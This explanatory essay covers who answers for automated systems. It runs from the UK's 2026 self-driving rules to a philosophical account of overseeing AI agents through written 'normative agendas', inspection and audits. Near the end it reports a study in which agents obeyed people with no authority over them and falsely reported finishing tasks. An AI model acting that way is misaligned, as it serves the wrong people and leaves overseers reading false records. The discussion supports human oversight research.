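If the nurse takes a driverless taxi instead, she is only a passenger. The self-driving entity is still responsible for whether the car can drive, and a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey, such as a car that gets stuck at a junction. It is a crime to run a vehicle on the road with nobody in a position to control it, or to cause or permit someone else to do so, unless the vehicle has an authorised feature and a licensed operator. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone.

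### What is in force at the end of 2026

Nobody can make the nurse's journey yet. In June 2026 the government's official text of the Act still marked all of Part 1, which contains the authorisation and licensing schemes, as not yet in force. The minister can't authorise any car until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the first one. The statement must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

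The Department for Transport (2026) published a consultation on these principles, *Automated vehicles*, on 17 June. According to the law firm CMS, the draft has ten principles, the consultation closed on 9 September, and full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027. The department's earlier call for evidence, *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*, covered authorisation, transition demands, operator licensing and fines. It closed in March, and the government had not formally responded when the law firm Simmons & Simmons wrote its *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* in the summer.

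Part of the Act is already in effect. Since 15 May 2026, companies have been able to apply for permits to carry passengers in automated vehicles, with or without a safety driver. In London, the government can grant a permit only if Transport for London consents. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported in October that no driverless passenger service had started there. The committee hadn't heard convincing plans for protecting passengers who are assaulted or fall ill when there is no driver to help.

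Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September under the older rules for private hire cars. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that those rules require a licensed driver who stays ready to intervene and remains legally responsible even while the software is driving. A journalist who took a ride described the driver's hands hovering over the steering wheel, as Uber's procedures had also required in Tempe.

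The immunity therefore wouldn't help these drivers and wouldn't have helped Vasquez. It applies only after the minister has decided that a car doesn't need watching. While companies are still finding out whether it does, the person at the wheel remains legally responsible as the driver. This is defensible, because somebody has to be ready to brake an unproven car, and immunity would give that person less reason to pay attention. But it makes the employer's role more important. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

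### How much of this carries over to software agents

The Act's most useful idea for agents is that a company shouldn't claim that a system can work unattended and then blame a person for not watching it. If a vendor advertises an agent that can run overnight without supervision, it's unreasonable to hold the employee who started it responsible for every step it took while she slept. A vendor whose agent needs watching should say so, and the employer has to give somebody time to watch it.

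The rules for a transition demand also make a good checklist for an approval gate. The reviewer has to notice the request and have enough time to understand it, and nothing dangerous should happen if she doesn't answer. The last requirement is much easier to meet for an office agent than for a car, because an agent about to email a report can usually wait until morning, while a car on a motorway can't do nothing. Singapore's framework already recommends refusing an action when no approver is available.

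An agent's request may be harder to understand than a situation on the road, though. A driver who looks up can see most of what matters through the windscreen, but someone asked to approve an agent's 150th action may need to know what happened in the previous 149. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even when each one was on the screen in front of them. Extra time helps only if the request includes the information the reviewer needs.

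The immunity is much harder to copy. Driving is one task, and every car on a given road has to follow the same traffic rules. The minister can compare a car with a careful and competent driver because people broadly agree on what such a driver does. An office agent might prepare accounts and answer complaints for a company with its own rules about both. No public authority has examined whether it can do these jobs unattended, and it's hard to see how one could examine every combination of tasks, tools and data.

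The user of a car also can't legitimately change much about how it drives. The nurse would lose her immunity if she tampered with the car to make it drive itself where it wasn't authorised to. By contrast, a company that deploys an agent normally chooses the agent's tools, permissions and instructions, and may change them every week, so the vendor can't reasonably answer for all the results. The EU's AI Act deals with this by giving the deployer duties and sometimes treating it as the provider.

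The comparison with self-driving cars is closer for agents with one narrow job. A payroll agent with a fixed set of tools and a cap on its transfers is somewhat like a car authorised to drive itself only on dry motorways. A financial regulator could plausibly test such an agent, specify the conditions in which it may run unattended, and name the company responsible for keeping it within them.

For most office agents, the human supervisor's employer is best placed to protect her, since it usually sets the agent's limits. It could promise in writing not to discipline her for what the agent does within those limits, unless she ignored a clear request that left her enough time to respond. She would still have other duties like the nurse's, such as not starting an agent that is obviously malfunctioning. The promise wouldn't bind a court or an angry client, but it would give the managers who set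 the limits a reason to set them carefully, since they could no longer blame her for problems she had no real chance to prevent.

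## Who answers for an agent that was instructed in advance: the secretary example

An employer can promise not to discipline a supervisor for what an agent does within its limits, but the people the agent harms may still want an explanation from her. Baum and colleagues argue that she owes them an explanation even if she did nothing wrong, because of what she could have done beforehand. Their example is an agent that works as a secretary.

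The agent's principal, the person it acts for, is a professor who leads a research group. The agent sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings, declines unimportant requests and passes difficult ones to her. It handles dozens of items an hour from students, collaborators, journalists and administrators.

### Why nobody notices the lost meetings

In one week the agent declines many requests for meetings. Each refusal makes sense because the professor is busy at that hour, the person is a stranger, or the topic is marginal. But students tend to ask at short notice, after collaborators and journalists have taken the free hours. Students therefore get more than their share of the refusals and lose their supervision. The professor regards supervision as one of her main duties and would never have chosen this result.

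She could approve every refusal herself, but apart from the time this would take, each refusal looks reasonable and she would probably approve it.

She could instead look at the totals on Friday. Suppose the agent received 60 requests and declined 20, which seems normal for a busy person. The totals would not show that it declined 9 of the 12 requests from students and only 11 of the 48 from everyone else. A breakdown by type of requester would show this, but the professor would have to think to ask for it, and the students would already have lost a week.

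Baum and colleagues explain the problem with a distinction from the philosophers Mecacci and Santoni de Sio between reasons close to a particular action, such as the fact that Tuesday at three is taken, and more remote reasons, such as the professor's commitment to her students. A self-driving car can respond perfectly to the close reasons, braking and merging at the right moments, and still fail to respond to its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Someone who reviews one action at a time mostly sees the close reasons, so the agent needs to have the remote ones before it starts.

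A human secretary would learn many of the professor's reasons by working in the department, and she could ask him whether he understood why students matter. Baum and colleagues think neither method is reliable with an AI agent, so she has to write her reasons down. A language model has probably learned that professors supervise students, but it has no information about how this professor ranks a student's problem against a journalist's deadline.

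### What goes into the agenda

Baum and colleagues call the written result a normative agenda. It states the conditions under which the professor delegates her correspondence, in a form that the agent can follow and she can later check and revise. It has four kinds of content:

- **Purposes:** what the agent should achieve, and which goal comes first when two conflict.
- **Limits of authority:** which actions, tools, data and people are within the agent's remit.
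- **Considerations:** the values, duties and norms that the agent should weigh when the rules don't settle a case.
- **Escalation triggers:** when the agent must stop and ask her.

Baum and colleagues want the agenda's considerations to give reasons that can outweigh each other, because a list of rules is not enough. Suppose a rule allows the agent to decline unsolicited media requests. This works until an old collaborator writes to the professor as a journalist. She could add an exception for him, but other cases would soon need exceptions too.

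Much of the agenda's content comes from the professor's roles. As a member of a university she has to keep certain things confidential, and as a supervisor she has to make time for students. Her roles can also conflict, for example when a student needs urgent help on the day a report to the funder is due. She may not realise that the agenda has to settle such a conflict until it happens.

An agenda has no effect unless something makes the agent follow it. Baum and colleagues want training that makes the agent responsive to reasons, along with limits built into its software and outside controls such as sandboxes and monitors. *Meaningful human command* (2023) explores a military forerunner of the agenda, directives that people would draw up before deploying autonomous weapons.

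### Revising the agenda after the first week

The professor writes the agenda, lets the agent work, inspects what it did and revises the agenda. She can test a draft in a simulation before the agent uses it. She might look at a single flagged action during the day, search for patterns every month, and rewrite the whole agenda when her job changes.

Inspection can reveal expectations that she had never put into words and cases in which the agent had to choose without guidance. It also gives other people an occasion to object. Suppose a student asks on Friday why he can't get a meeting, and the professor goes back through the week's refusals. Her agenda might change like this:

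| | First version | Added after the first week |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Answer routine mail, arrange meetings, and keep two mornings a week free for writing | See every student who asks within a week, even if this uses a free morning |
| Limits of authority | Accept or decline meetings of up to an hour; never send out unpublished manuscripts | Move meetings with journalists to make room for students |
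| Considerations | People rely on me to keep appointments | Students often ask late because they have only just got stuck, so short notice doesn't make a request less important |
| Escalation triggers | Ask me about anything from the funder | Ask me before turning down the same student twice in two weeks |

The new trigger would have exposed the problem during the week. If the group has six students, at least three of the nine refusals went to a student the agent had already turned down. The professor would have answered a few questions instead of reviewing 60 requests. Software can apply this trigger by counting refusals, whereas the sentence about short notice relies on the model's judgement. The revision may also cause new problems, such as researchers who aren't students losing their meetings, so the next inspection should check for that.

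Baum and colleagues distinguish inspection from a periodic look at totals because the professor compares the record with her commitments and then changes the agenda. But the first week's agenda didn't mention supervision. The student's complaint revealed the problem, as it would have without any agenda. Having an agenda starts to help in the second week, when the agent has better instructions and the professor knows what to look for. She might have spared the students the lost week by testing the first draft of the agenda on last term's email.

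### Meaningful human control

Baum and colleagues build on the idea of meaningful human control, which comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that this control requires more than a person's presence. Someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on doesn't have it. They set two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

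Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that it would act differently if they changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves from those of huskies without error. It actually relied on snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The secretary agent has a similar fault if it treats short notice as a sign that a meeting is unimportant, which might work for meetings with salespeople but fails for meetings with students.

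Tracing means that the system's behaviour leads back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its behaviour. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink.

One person has to have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the agent's engineers know it gives short notice too much weight but assume each customer will watch for the effects. The professor accepts that she is responsible but believes the agent understands her priorities. Then nobody meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it, and count it as a responsibility gap.

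They also point out that people can improve control by changing a system's surroundings. Self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists could have their own lanes. Similarly, the professor could reserve four hours a week that only students can book. This would protect most of their supervision without requiring the agent to understand why it matters. Because she can clearly foresee this duty, reserving the hours is a better control than giving the agent a paragraph about her values.

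There is some disagreement about whose reasons should count. If the professor told the agent to keep students away, it would be following her reasons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a person can have meaningful control while pursuing bad goals. Baum and colleagues read Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) as requiring the system to track the reasons that really apply, whether or not they motivate her. Veluwenkamp also sees a difficulty with this, because an agent's response to a reason that applies to everyone doesn't tell us who is in control. Baum and colleagues answer that the reasons in an agenda belong to a particular person because of her roles. These students have a claim on this professor because she supervises them.

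### Why she might be answerable without being at fault

Baum and colleagues' argument has the following steps:

1. A person's role can give her a duty to guard others against certain harms. A driver must guard against collisions, and a supervisor against leaving students without help.
2. The agenda sets out what the professor's roles require of her, so it expresses the same duties.
3. When she works through an agent, guarding against those harms consists in writing, checking and revising the agenda.
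4. By overseeing the agent in this way, she is therefore carrying out her duty.
5. What a person has to answer for after a harm depends on what she had a duty to guard against beforehand.
6. So if the agent causes a harm of that kind, she has to answer for it, even if she carried out the duty well.

The third step is questionable, because the professor could also protect her students by reserving hours for them or by not using the agent. Baum and colleagues reply that deciding whether to deploy the agent is part of the oversight. But if every sensible precaution counts as part of maintaining the agenda, the step is true mainly by definition.

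The conclusion doesn't depend on it. Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, holds in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harms of that type. The professor meets both conditions because she put the agent to work and had a duty to supervise her students. She would meet them even if she had never written an agenda, though having written one lets her give a better answer.

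Kiener defends this view, which he also sets out in *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child despite driving carefully. Most people would find it callous if the driver told the parents that the death was just bad luck and had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes them an account of what he did and an assurance that he took care.

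Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has good reason to take his children to the beach but fails to, he still has reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or apologising. The driver tried to prevent accidents and one happened anyway, so answering the parents is part of the next best thing. Kiener calls this the best explanation of the case but concedes that the argument isn't conclusive.

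The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees. He holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. On this view, the careful driver has nothing to answer for, because he has no reason to change how he makes decisions. Shoemaker could add that the driver owes the parents only sympathy, but they seem entitled to more, which favours Kiener. Even if a witness told them what happened, only the driver could explain what he was trying to do and acknowledge his part in it.

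The professor can answer her students in several ways. She can justify the refusals by showing that the other commitments were more urgent. She can offer an excuse, admitting that the agenda should have mentioned supervision but explaining why she couldn't reasonably have known. She can deny that the agent caused the problem, or she can apologise. She can be blamed only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse. But she has to answer even if she doesn't know how the agent weighed the requests, because the students' claim rests on her duty to them.

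### Four failures and who answers for each

Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways in which this kind of oversight can fail. In the secretary example they might look like this:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda never mentions supervision | The professor |
| Translation | The agenda explains why students matter, but the software reduces it to a list of important contacts that leaves them out | The provider |
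| Compliance | The software passes on the right instructions, but the agent turns students away anyway | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody compares the refusals with the agenda | The professor if she skipped it, or the provider if the record is unreadable |

Baum and colleagues usually treat the principal and the deployer as the same person, but they are different if a university buys the agent for its staff. The university would then have to answer for it if it gave the professor no time to inspect the record, or if its policy stopped her from putting students first. She would still have to explain how she used the time and freedom she had.

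It may be difficult to tell which failure has occurred. An investigator could give ten fresh copies of the agent the same agenda and 60 requests. If two copies turn most of the students away and the rest don't, the agent probably doesn't comply reliably. If all ten turn most of them away, the fault is more likely in the agenda or in how the software translates it.

The professor and the provider could easily disagree about which of those it is. Suppose the agenda includes the instruction "look after my students", and the agent sends them friendly messages but no appointments. The provider will say that she should have mentioned meetings, and she will say that any secretary would have understood. Her case is stronger if the provider advertised an agent that understands ordinary instructions, and weaker if it told customers to spell out their priorities.

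Both may have to answer. Kiener rejects the idea that each person's responsibility shrinks when more people share it. In one of his examples, Carol's software speeds up a car because the fog seems to have cleared, and Dan has fitted tyres with poor grip. The car would not have crashed without both decisions, and Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash.

Kiener admits that this can leave too many people answerable. A student can't question everyone who helped build, sell and configure an agent, and it would be arbitrary to pick one of them. Kiener suggests that someone can volunteer to answer, which makes it fair to question that person. Baum and colleagues regard the order in which people should answer as a governance problem that institutions can solve.

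The student would naturally ask the professor first. This could make her a moral crumple zone, taking blame that belongs to the provider, but a good record would protect her. If the agenda put students first and the agent ignored it, she can show the student the agenda and the record of what the agent did, and join him in asking the provider why.

Baum and colleagues leave out agents with several principals, groups of agents, and agents whose principal is an institution. This excludes many agents that companies use. A purchasing agent acts for a whole company, and a help-desk agent serves both the employee who files a ticket and the department that set its limits. Someone would have to decide whose agenda counts before applying the four failures to either agent.

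### Foresight, luck and control on paper

Suppose a confidential manuscript leaks through an exchange unlike anything in the agent's record. Shoemaker objects that a person is answerable only if she had an opportunity, in that situation, to respond to the reasons against what happened. Kiener replies that an earlier opportunity is enough. The professor couldn't foresee this particular leak, but she could take precautions against leaks.

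How far this reply goes depends on how broadly one describes the type of harm. Leaking a manuscript is specific enough for her to take precautions against. "Upsetting a colleague" is so broad that no precaution could cover every case, and it would be strange to make her answer for them all. Baum and colleagues limit her answerability to harms that her roles require her to guard against. This helps, although people will disagree about where a role ends.

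The reply also identifies someone who can be asked to answer for what happened, though that person isn't necessarily to blame. Kiener thinks that if people were asked to answer in a fair way, there would be little need for blame unless an inquiry uncovered fault. That seems right for a week of missed meetings. After a serious injury, the victim would probably also want compensation, which is a separate question.

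Luck raises another difficulty. Two professors could write identical agendas that omit supervision, and nothing would go wrong for the one whose students book a month ahead, while the other's students ask late and lose their meetings. Baum and colleagues reply that answerability doesn't depend on whether events turned out well, and that luck matters only to whether the professor can justify or excuse what happened. This reply works for blame, since both professors made the same omission, but it works less well for answerability, because Kiener's account requires a harm to answer for and only one professor has students with a complaint. Who owes an explanation therefore still depends on luck, as it does for two equally careful lorry drivers.

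In practice, an agenda and a schedule of inspections could create an illusion of control. The professor might sign the same agenda every term and never read the record. Baum and colleagues concede that their proposal can't prevent this, but they think it makes the pretence easier to detect, and the professor remains answerable whether or not she filled in the forms.

To test for tracking, someone could delete the sentences about students from a copy of the agenda and run the same 60 requests several times with each version. If the agent treats students the same way under both, those sentences have no effect on that treatment. It would also help to ask principals how much control they think they have and compare their answers with what they actually change. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) similarly combines drivers' reports with measures of their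 behaviour in partly automated cars.

Public documents describe records of what agents do much more often than ways to act on those records. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 46 research papers and 17 other sources about agents. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37 of the 63. Only 6 made clear where somebody could check or stop an action, 2 described how to recover from a mistake, and 1 described a way for affected people to challenge what the agent did. The sample wasn't representative, and companies may have controls they don't publish. But the count supports the worry that an organisation could have a complete log while a student has nowhere to complain. Baum and colleagues agree that students need a recognised right to object and the means to use it, and they leave institutions to provide both.

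### When an agent shouldn't be deployed yet

Baum and colleagues set three conditions for the technology. The professor must be able to express her reasons without the software reducing them to fixed rules. She must be able to compare the record with the agenda, including patterns across many actions, so the record must be short enough to read. When she revises the agenda, the change must reach the agent reliably and before the next inspection.

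Their main reason for doubting that present agents meet these conditions is a 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues, who tried to provoke failures in working agents and catalogued eleven kinds. Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, and some reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. The second failure is especially bad for inspection, because the professor may be reading a false record. Since the researchers set out to provoke failures, their study doesn't measure how common these are in ordinary use.

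Baum and colleagues would postpone high-risk uses until agents meet these conditions, rather than lower the standard so that current agents pass. The conclusion is sound if one accepts their conditions, and an organisation can often apply it to part of a job. The professor could let the agent arrange meetings with collaborators now and handle every refusal to a student herself until she has reason to trust it.

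### Auditing the people who configure agents

The example so far assumes that the professor wrote her own agenda. In a university with 400 professors, many would probably start from a default written by the IT department or the provider and change very little. If that default ranks requests by how early people make them, its author has reduced supervision across the university, even though nobody decided to.

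*The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) argues that configuring an agent is a form of power and that organisations should track it like any other. The paper uses the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between having a formal right to give orders and getting people to obey. Shariff claims that an agent has no ambitions of its own and is therefore a perfect instrument for whoever configures it. The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents aren't that obedient, but people who configure them can still affect many decisions without appearing in any of them.

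An auditor using Shariff's model would ask who sets or approves the agent's goals, who decides what it may do, and who controls the records it checks to see whether it has permission. The department that builds and runs the agents shouldn't be the only one to judge the answers. Shariff recommends a board's risk committee, an internal audit team or an outside firm.

The audit should also compare official authority with what people actually do. In Shariff's illustration, a company's policy says that a regional director must approve large discounts, but the sales staff still take them to her predecessor, whom they trust. An agent configured from the policy would have no record of this practice. Shariff proposes scoring the size of such gaps and wants three people to confirm each score before anyone uses it. A manager confirms that the written policy is current, an engineer confirms that the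 evidence is complete, and someone from compliance, audit or risk confirms that the proposed use is proportionate.

Shariff acknowledges that these measures are untested and plans a pilot. Requiring three signatures for every professor's agenda would be excessive, and auditors would have to read a lot of private correspondence. Auditing the shared default would take much less work and could protect the students of all 400 professors.
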